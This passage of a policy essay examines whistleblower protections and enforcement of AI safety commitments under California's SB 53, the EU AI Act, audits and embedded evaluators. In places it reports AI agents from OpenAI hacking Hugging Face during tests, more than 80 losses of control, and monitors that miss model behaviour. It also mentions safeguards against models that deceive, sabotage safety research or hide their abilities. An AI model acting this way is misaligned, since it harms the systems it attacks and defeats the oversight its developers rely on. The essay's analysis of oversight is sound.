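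The researchers whom OpenAI fired in October deny dealing with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). That denial is a good answer to an accusation of leaking. But in a state that doesn't protect reports made as part of an employee's job, it could also help the employer argue that they weren't whistleblowers. An employee there who stays within their duties to avoid being fired can lose legal protection by doing so.

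Ganz and Koch recommend a clause that explicitly protects reports made in the course of someone's work. Employers could then no longer argue that such reports are unprotected, and the change would have little downside. A report would still have to concern a violation or danger and go to someone the law recognises, so the clause wouldn't protect every conversation with an outside evaluator.

### Proving why the company fired someone

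Retaliation is hard to prove because a company seldom writes down that it fired someone for making a report. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation eases this problem, and Gitau and colleagues propose adding it to the federal bill. The presumption might have helped the OpenAI executive who lost her job weeks after objecting to the company's "adult mode", if the law protected her objection.

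A manager can wait 91 days to retaliate, or retaliate without firing anyone. *AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign page on whistleblowing policies, quotes one AI company employee who told the group to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating people or reducing their responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", as any workable definition must, but a vindictive manager would describe a bad review in those terms.

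The company also holds most of the evidence. AIWI notes that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over discussions of a whistleblower's report. If company lawyers attended meetings about a tester's complaint, the tester may never learn what managers said there. A presumption of retaliation helps because the company then has to justify how it treated the tester, although it can still win by producing evidence of real misconduct by the tester.

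### Doubt, loyalty and the fear of wasted effort

An employee has to be confident that something is wrong before legal protections matter. In an early survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), about half of the respondents from leading AI companies doubted their ability to judge whether what they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Most didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. These results come from *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. The episode's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who respond to a whistleblowing group may not be typical of their colleagues.

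Some employees may not know their company's whistleblowing policy because they are reluctant to be seen learning about it. One employee told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. A former employee said that managers were automatically told who had taken part in training on the procedures.

AIWI has since developed a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people might raise, what holds them back and which channels they would use. Until AIWI publishes its promised report, the early survey remains the main source of figures. Getting honest answers will be difficult. AIWI assures participants that it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different data, but the apparent contradiction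 could easily put a nervous engineer off finishing the survey.

AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant for employees who doubt their own judgement. They can anonymously consult independent experts, chosen jointly with AIWI, without revealing confidential information. An expert could say whether leaving out a certain kind of biology test is usually serious, but couldn't examine the results. Employees may also be afraid to use the service. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety groups.

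Some employees may stay silent because they believe in the company's mission. An employee who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing development on its own might worry that a damaging report would hand the lead to a less careful company. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether managers made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and proper debate. This is sensible advice for ordinary disagreements, but people who admire their colleagues will nearly always credit them with good intentions. No survey has measured how much this loyalty matters, and the law can do little about it. A trustworthy internal channel could do more, since it would let employees fix a problem without hurting the company.

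Other employees stay silent because they expect a report to achieve nothing. Ganz and Koch propose deadlines as part of the remedy. In the EU, an authority has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Employees then at least know that someone has read the report, though an official can meet both deadlines without doing anything useful. Ganz and Koch also want authorities to publish anonymised figures on the outcomes of past reports, which would give employees better information than rumour.

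### The companies' own channels

Most whistleblowers try their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), about three quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had initially raised their concerns internally, as had the people involved in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. The 95% figure is weaker evidence against internal channels than it may seem. Much of it is to be expected, because internal reporting is so common and a company can't punish someone for a secret report to the government that it doesn't know about.

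The law gives employees one reason to report outside the company as well as internally. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who report internally but not to the SEC, as AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains. California's laws protect internal reports, but the National Whistleblower Center still advises people to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest.

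OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading American developers known to have published a dedicated whistleblowing policy.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | The compliance team, which runs the hotline; staff can also go to managers, HR or legal | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
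| Anonymity | A hotline that lets the company reply without learning who is writing | An anonymous reporting tool from the company NAVEX |
| Independence | Compliance coordinates the review, but its independence from executives and lawyers is unclear | A senior insider handles reports |
| Access to the board | Compliance can pass a concern to a board committee; employees have no stated right of appeal | AIWI's account mentions no appeal |
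| Checks on the channel | None promised | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI covers more subjects, but it handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. In a misconduct case, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, compliance staff and experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this check is not a formal investigation.

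OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, so a skipped biological-weapons test could be either. If managers skipped the test on purpose, the tester should probably report misconduct. If the tester reports a safety concern instead, compliance could find that the appropriate executives had considered the matter and close the case. The two employees who reportedly warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have received that answer, because executives had already heard their warnings and decided to keep testing fast.

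AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy fully or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had made on the previous version. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It has also moved the central role in handling reports from its legal team to compliance, which reduces a conflict of interest. AIWI still sees no appeal process, little evidence of independence and no clear sign that an employee could enforce the company's promises in court. The policy also doesn't mention the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires for covered employees, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

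One safeguard for anonymous reporting seems to have weakened. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The general rules in the 2026 version don't repeat the ban. OpenAI now says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person and will respect requests for anonymity. Those assurances are useful, but if only three people knew about a skipped test, a manager could work out who reported it without metadata.

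Anthropic's anonymous channel has a narrower subject, breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it lost some of its value when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It may be open to more people, though, since research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. The company handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes for staff, an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

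### The policies nobody outside can read

When AIWI began its campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it tracked that had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published a partial policy, which leaves Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral without one. AIWI's campaign table still lists those four as unpublished. It also lists Anthropic that way, perhaps because the table is out of date or because Anthropic's policy covers only one subject.

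The four companies aren't equally silent about their whistleblowing policies. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. One company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

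A company seems to gain little from keeping its whistleblowing policy private. The document describes who reads complaints and how quickly they reply, which would hardly help a competitor. Publishing it would let employees read it without asking a manager and let applicants compare employers. It would also expose weak policies. AIWI reports that a review of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands ranked Google's among the bottom three.

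A good policy can still fail if people don't trust it, so AIWI also asks companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive, how many reporters stay anonymous and how many leave the company afterwards. More reports aren't necessarily a bad sign. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed American companies found that those with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Companies that encourage reporting may also be better run in other ways, so reporting may not fully explain the difference.

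About half of the companies in a 2024 Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing. None of the six AI companies does so regularly, although Anthropic once gave METR some information about how staff used its channel.

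## What can an authority do once it has been told?

Suppose the tester who saw managers skip a biological-weapons evaluation reports it to California's attorney general. The law may protect the tester's job, but the report alone does not penalise the company. For that, the attorney general needs a rule that the company has broken, enough expertise to prove the breach, and a sanction large enough to matter to the company. California has the rule and a small sanction. The European Union has a much larger sanction, while the US federal government has mostly collected voluntary promises.

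### California's million-dollar limit

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding. METR explains that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, whether it broke its framework, made a false statement about catastrophic risk or failed to file a required report.

Under SB 53, the attorney general has to bring any case over a company's safety violations. Whistleblowers can sue only when a company violates their own rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A tester fired for reporting a skipped evaluation can therefore sue over the dismissal but not over the evaluation. If the attorney general's office is too busy to sue or doubts the evidence, the tester can't sue in its place. The False Claims Act, by contrast, lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf.

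Apart from whistleblowers, the state has few ways to find out about a skipped evaluation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends instead on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

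Companies report to a second agency, the Office of Emergency Services. They must tell it about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A skipped evaluation isn't an incident, so the tester's report goes to the attorney general. But the company may have sent the office a summary that doesn't mention the skipped evaluation, and officials would notice only if they compared the two documents.

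Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these filings could become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. Outsiders can't do this analysis because the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

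From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on incidents, and the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised report on disclosures by covered employees. Until then, the public can't tell whether any covered employee has used the law. The attorney general's report may leave out some useful tips, because it doesn't have to include those that other employees send under California's general whistleblower law.

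The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny relative to these companies' revenue. Ganz and Koch note that annual revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than two hours. Even for a company that only just counts as a large developer, with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that legislators cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million during drafting.

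Better whistleblower protection can't make up for a fine this small. In the earlier example, skipping the tests was worth $10 million to the company. Even if an employee reported every such breach and the state won every case, the company would pay $1 million and keep $9 million for each one. The state's lawyers might find further violations, such as a false public report and a misleading summary, but three violations would cost at most $3 million. The publicity might hurt the company more than the fine, particularly if it was about to sell shares to the public.

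### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, which would accuse OpenAI again in September, said the company appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

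OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

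The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out the autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a framework does little to restrain a company that can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

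The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No case over the release has become public.

The Midas Project based its accusation on public documents. It could compare OpenAI's promise with the company's stated reason for not applying the safeguards, but it couldn't see how staff had interpreted the promise beforehand, which an employee might have known. If emails from before the launch showed that managers considered the safeguards compulsory and released the model without them, the state would have had evidence of a breach instead of an argument about wording. Emails showing that managers thought the safeguards weren't required would have helped to clear the company.

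### An attack the law did not cover

SB 53 proved even less useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. State officials said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. So an employee who told the state that OpenAI hadn't reported the attack would have been describing something the law allowed.

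Scott Wiener, whose broader bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without waiting for an amendment. His office announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint relies on unfair-competition and nuisance laws much older than SB 53.

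### Can the law on deception fill the gap?

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It could cover many safety commitments that SB 53 leaves out, because it applies to companies of any size and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. For example, a company may have deceived its customers if it skipped an evaluation it had promised only in a blog post, then told them it had run the evaluation.

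A whistleblower's evidence suits this kind of case well because the state already has the company's public statement and needs to show that it was false or misleading. A test log or an internal message may be enough. For example, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An employee could tell the state what happened in the undisclosed incidents.

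Deception law also has serious limits. It deals with what a company says, so a company that openly announces it is cutting its tests hasn't deceived anyone. Breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive. The state may have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept claiming to follow it after it had stopped. A phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" gives a court little to test. And if companies lose lawsuits over detailed safety statements, their lawyers may advise them to publish vaguer ones, which would leave outsiders and employees with less to check.

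The nuisance claim avoids some of these problems because it concerns the danger itself. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments interfere with rights the public shares and wants a court to order the company to remove the danger. The argument is untested, so an employee elsewhere can't rely on it.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the civil penalties would come to $400,000. If the court counted every misleading message, the total could be far higher. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic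 mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

Other states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the conduct and seek fines if the company violates the order.

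California has another source of influence over OpenAI, which began as a charity. The attorney general supervises charitable assets, so OpenAI had to negotiate with his office when it restructured. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office says it secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His authority over charitable assets gives the state no similar influence over Google or Meta.

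### Larger fines in Europe

The tester could also report the skipped evaluation to the European Commission's AI Office, using the reporting tool the Commission launched in November 2025. Officials can use the tool to ask an anonymous whistleblower follow-up questions, for example when the first message leaves out a date or the name of a test. Koch's biography in the guide by Ganz and Koch calls it the first whistleblowing channel in the world to specialise in AI. Ganz and Koch both advised the office on the tool, so they aren't neutral judges of its quality.

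For the tool's first eight months, the office could receive reports about the most capable models but couldn't punish their developers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

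The table compares the most that a company with $5 billion in revenue could pay by each route. The last column uses the earlier example of a breach worth $10 million. With a 12% chance of punishment, the fine had to exceed about $83 million to make that breach unprofitable.

| Legal route | Maximum penalty | Enough to deter the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No |
| SB 53, three violations | $3 million | No |
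| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by each of two defendants | $400,000 | No |
| Unfair Competition Law, 100,000 violations by each of two defendants | $500 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act | About $150 million | Yes |
| Voluntary promise to the White House | Nothing | No |

Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so the threat of European penalties is weaker than the table suggests. But it is still large enough for a higher chance of detection to affect a company's decision.

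The AI Office also has more to check a whistleblower's report against than California's authorities do. METR explains that companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must send the office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. This report describes how the company assessed the model's risks and justifies why it considers them acceptable. If a tester tells the office that an evaluation described there never took place, officials can ask the company for the results. In California, the corresponding public report need only summarise the company's assessments.

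But Europe's rule is less direct than California's. Because the Code is only one way to comply with the AI Act, a company that skipped a promised evaluation might argue that it had assessed the risk by other means. The AI Office would then have to judge whether those means were adequate. The office has had enforcement powers for only four months, and European investigations of large companies often take years, so it is too early to tell much about how it will use them.

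### Federal promises and a weakened testing centre

If a tester told the federal government that a company had broken a promise to the White House, no agency could punish the company for that alone. The eight commitments of 2023 were voluntary, and the accord of September 2026 carries no penalties. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't explained how it will check on them.

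The government's process for reviewing new models has the same weakness. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies could submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework. There may be security reasons for the secrecy, but employees who have never seen the rules can't recognise when their company breaches them.

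The government can still act forcefully when it chooses. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. An insider's report could presumably prompt similar action if officials thought national security was at stake. But they would be responding to the danger, so a company that had broken a promise about a less alarming model would run little risk of such action.

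The federal body best placed to judge such a report is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests new models. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials, who wouldn't be named, as saying that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

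Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Neither news report describes this happening, and some people think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have more trouble noticing interference. A tester deciding whether to send the centre evidence might also wonder who in the White House would read it.

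The centre has been unstable too. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would cover 18 engineers at the median pay for an Anthropic engineer.

### Who can judge a technical report?

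Investigators need little technical knowledge to check some reports. If a company promises in its framework to run a named evaluation before every release, and a tester identifies a release that went ahead without it, an investigator can ask for the results and see that there are none.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was much harder because officials would have had to rely on indirect tests, which OpenAI itself didn't regard as definitive, to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods. Reports about monitoring raise similar problems. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. If an employee reports that one of these monitors misses certain behaviour, an official can't tell whether that is a serious failure or a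 routine imperfection without knowing how such monitors work and how often they fail.

Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These specialists could help the state ask for the right records. One expert would struggle to keep up with several companies that release new models every few months, though outside consultants could help with a large case.

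The state also has to compete for such people with the companies it investigates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that one contributor has since gone to work at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and that a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

The report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Requiring companies to name their tests, deadlines and thresholds would reduce the need for scarce experts, because an investigator who has never trained a model could check more of employees' reports.

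## Can audits and embedded evaluators do the job instead?

If California required regular audits, its attorney general wouldn't have to wait for a tip about a skipped biological-weapons evaluation. An external auditor, whom a company hires or an authority appoints to check compliance, would ask for the results and find that there were none. An embedded evaluator might find out even sooner. Embedded evaluators belong to outside organisations but work inside an AI company for long periods with much the same access as its staff, so one could be at the meeting where managers decide to skip the test.

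American AI companies began to adopt both ideas in the autumn of 2026, so far voluntarily.

### How an audit of a safety framework works

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. They call these checks "reviews" because they are meant to be voluntary, whereas an audit usually tests compliance with a legal duty and follows a more formal procedure. SB 53 has since legally required large developers to follow their frameworks, so the same design could be used for voluntary reviews or audits.

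A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. If a framework requires five biology tests, the auditor checks that the company ran five, and someone else has to decide whether five are enough. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to all 12 frameworks they scored.

The company or the auditor first has to turn the framework's promises into specific checks. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise that a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, will be kept accurate after the model's release. The company could break this into controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The auditor can answer yes or no for each control. Grading the promise as written would be cheaper, but two auditors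 might well disagree, as Wang and colleagues sometimes did when they scored the vaguely worded White House commitments.

The auditor then gathers evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds. The last column of the table applies them to an evaluation that managers skipped.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public reports | Who was responsible for the evaluation, but probably not that it never took place |
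| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, written procedures | A release that managers approved without a test report |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, meetings | An engineer's account of why managers skipped the evaluation |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, the auditor's own tests | No trace of the evaluation in the logs |

An auditor who sees only structural evidence could easily pass a company that had skipped the evaluation. Technical evidence gives the most assurance but also exposes the most secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a security review in which an insider from Amazon Web Services found a weakness and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive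 information, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Auditors usually test a random sample of controls, so they can miss lapses. Suppose a framework requires 100 checks in a year and the auditor examines 20 of them. If the company skipped one check, the auditor has a 20% chance of picking it. If the company skipped five, the chance of picking at least one is about 68%. An audit is therefore better at detecting repeated lapses than a single serious one, unless someone tells the auditor where to look.

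The company's board and managers would normally receive the detailed findings, but outsiders may get much less. The company could keep the audit secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a full report. Nuclear plants disclose that their industry association reviews them but keep the results confidential. Homewood and colleagues suggest that staff could read a lightly redacted version under a nondisclosure agreement. That would help enforcement, because an engineer who knows a test never took place could spot a report that lists it as complete.

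A bad finding in a voluntary audit has no automatic consequences. The company might delay a release until it has fixed the most important problems, or go ahead without fixing them. Even the most thorough approach that Homewood and colleagues describe involves only one audit every 12 months, and a company can release several models in that time. But they also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so an audit can have some effect before it starts.

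### Why employees may hold back from auditors

Staff interviews are among the best ways to find out what happened, but employees may censor themselves out of the same fear and doubt that keep them from reporting elsewhere. Their pay may depend on a successful launch, which gives a whole team a reason to keep quiet. They may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and ignored it. But Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

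Employees have little legal protection in the United States for talking to auditors. California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to authorities and to certain people within the company, but neither clearly covers reports to an auditor the company has hired. An engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during its audit of the Hugging Face attack. The company says he violated clear policies, but his dismissal may still have made other employees more cautious.

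Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, a plain explanation of what staff may tell the auditor, and strong whistleblower protections. Legislators could add external auditors and embedded evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report to. Otherwise, the law protects employees better for reporting to a higher authority than for answering an auditor's questions.

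### Who is qualified to audit an AI company?

Few organisations have all the skills an audit needs. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run an audit and protect secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their expertise in the most advanced AI as low. AI evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but in 2025 they had limited staff and no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues favour combining an accounting firm with AI specialists, which costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

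Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. They want to keep large clients, and a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who expose a client's fraud often lose the client. But auditors also have a reputation to protect, since companies hire well-known auditors partly because outsiders trust them. An auditor that sells the same company consulting or model tests has a further conflict of interest, so Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing one that doesn't.

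Even a skilled and honest auditor may be unable to check whether a company has followed a vague framework. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No evidence could show that Anthropic had broken that promise. The auditor could at least report that the wording was untestable, which would put pressure on the company to rewrite it. An employee who noticed the same problem would have no violation to report.

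### The audit duty that California dropped

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted copy of the report and show the attorney general the full version on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

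A draft of SB 53 revived the idea in 2025, with annual audits starting much later, in 2030, but legislators removed it before they passed the bill. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois now all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires annual audits from January 2028.

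The case for requiring audits by law is that a company can otherwise avoid one when it expects bad news. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission compliance reviews, but most companies with safety frameworks had not. A legal requirement would also apply to competitors, so a careful company wouldn't bear the cost alone.

Opponents can point to the fees, the staff time and the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues accept that audits may cost too much for small companies. That matters less under SB 53, which requires frameworks only from large developers. Leaks are a more serious concern, although companies can limit the risk by keeping sensitive documents in a monitored room and recording which files an auditor opens.

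The lack of an agreed standard is harder to overcome. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. If legislators required an audit of that risk, the auditor could therefore offer only an opinion.

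Cotra's objection is weaker when the question is whether a company ran a test it had promised. An auditor can settle that from the test records, even if experts disagree about what the results mean. California could therefore have begun with narrow audits of precise promises. A start date of 2030 would have given auditors time to develop better methods, but for the four years before that, the state would have relied mainly on employees to reveal that a company had broken its framework.

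### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the commitments of 2023, were not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

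- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

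The accord creates no new legal duties and no penalties. Trump told reporters it was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to deadlines for the commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

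There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date and still have no findings at the end of 2027. An auditor may also start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Each company is to set its own internal standards, so a company that chooses easy ones would pass more easily.

The accord's audits might not show whether a company kept its safety commitments, which is what concerns a whistleblower. They test whether a company's controls work, so an auditor could find that a company monitors its models well without checking whether it ran a biological-weapons evaluation that its framework required. If the auditor does find a broken commitment, under the accord, the report goes to the company's own board, which can order a remedy but has no reason to seek a fine.

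An employee could still make the accord matter in court. A company might break SB 53's rule against false statements or California's law on deceptive business practices if it announced that its auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk when it knew the auditor had not. An employee who had seen the auditor's findings could report the false claim to the attorney general.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

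In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. Their job includes reporting incidents and verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

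Outsiders used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how a company monitors the models it uses internally. Apollo has a stake in the idea, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports its point because the agents ran on experimental models that no customer had used.

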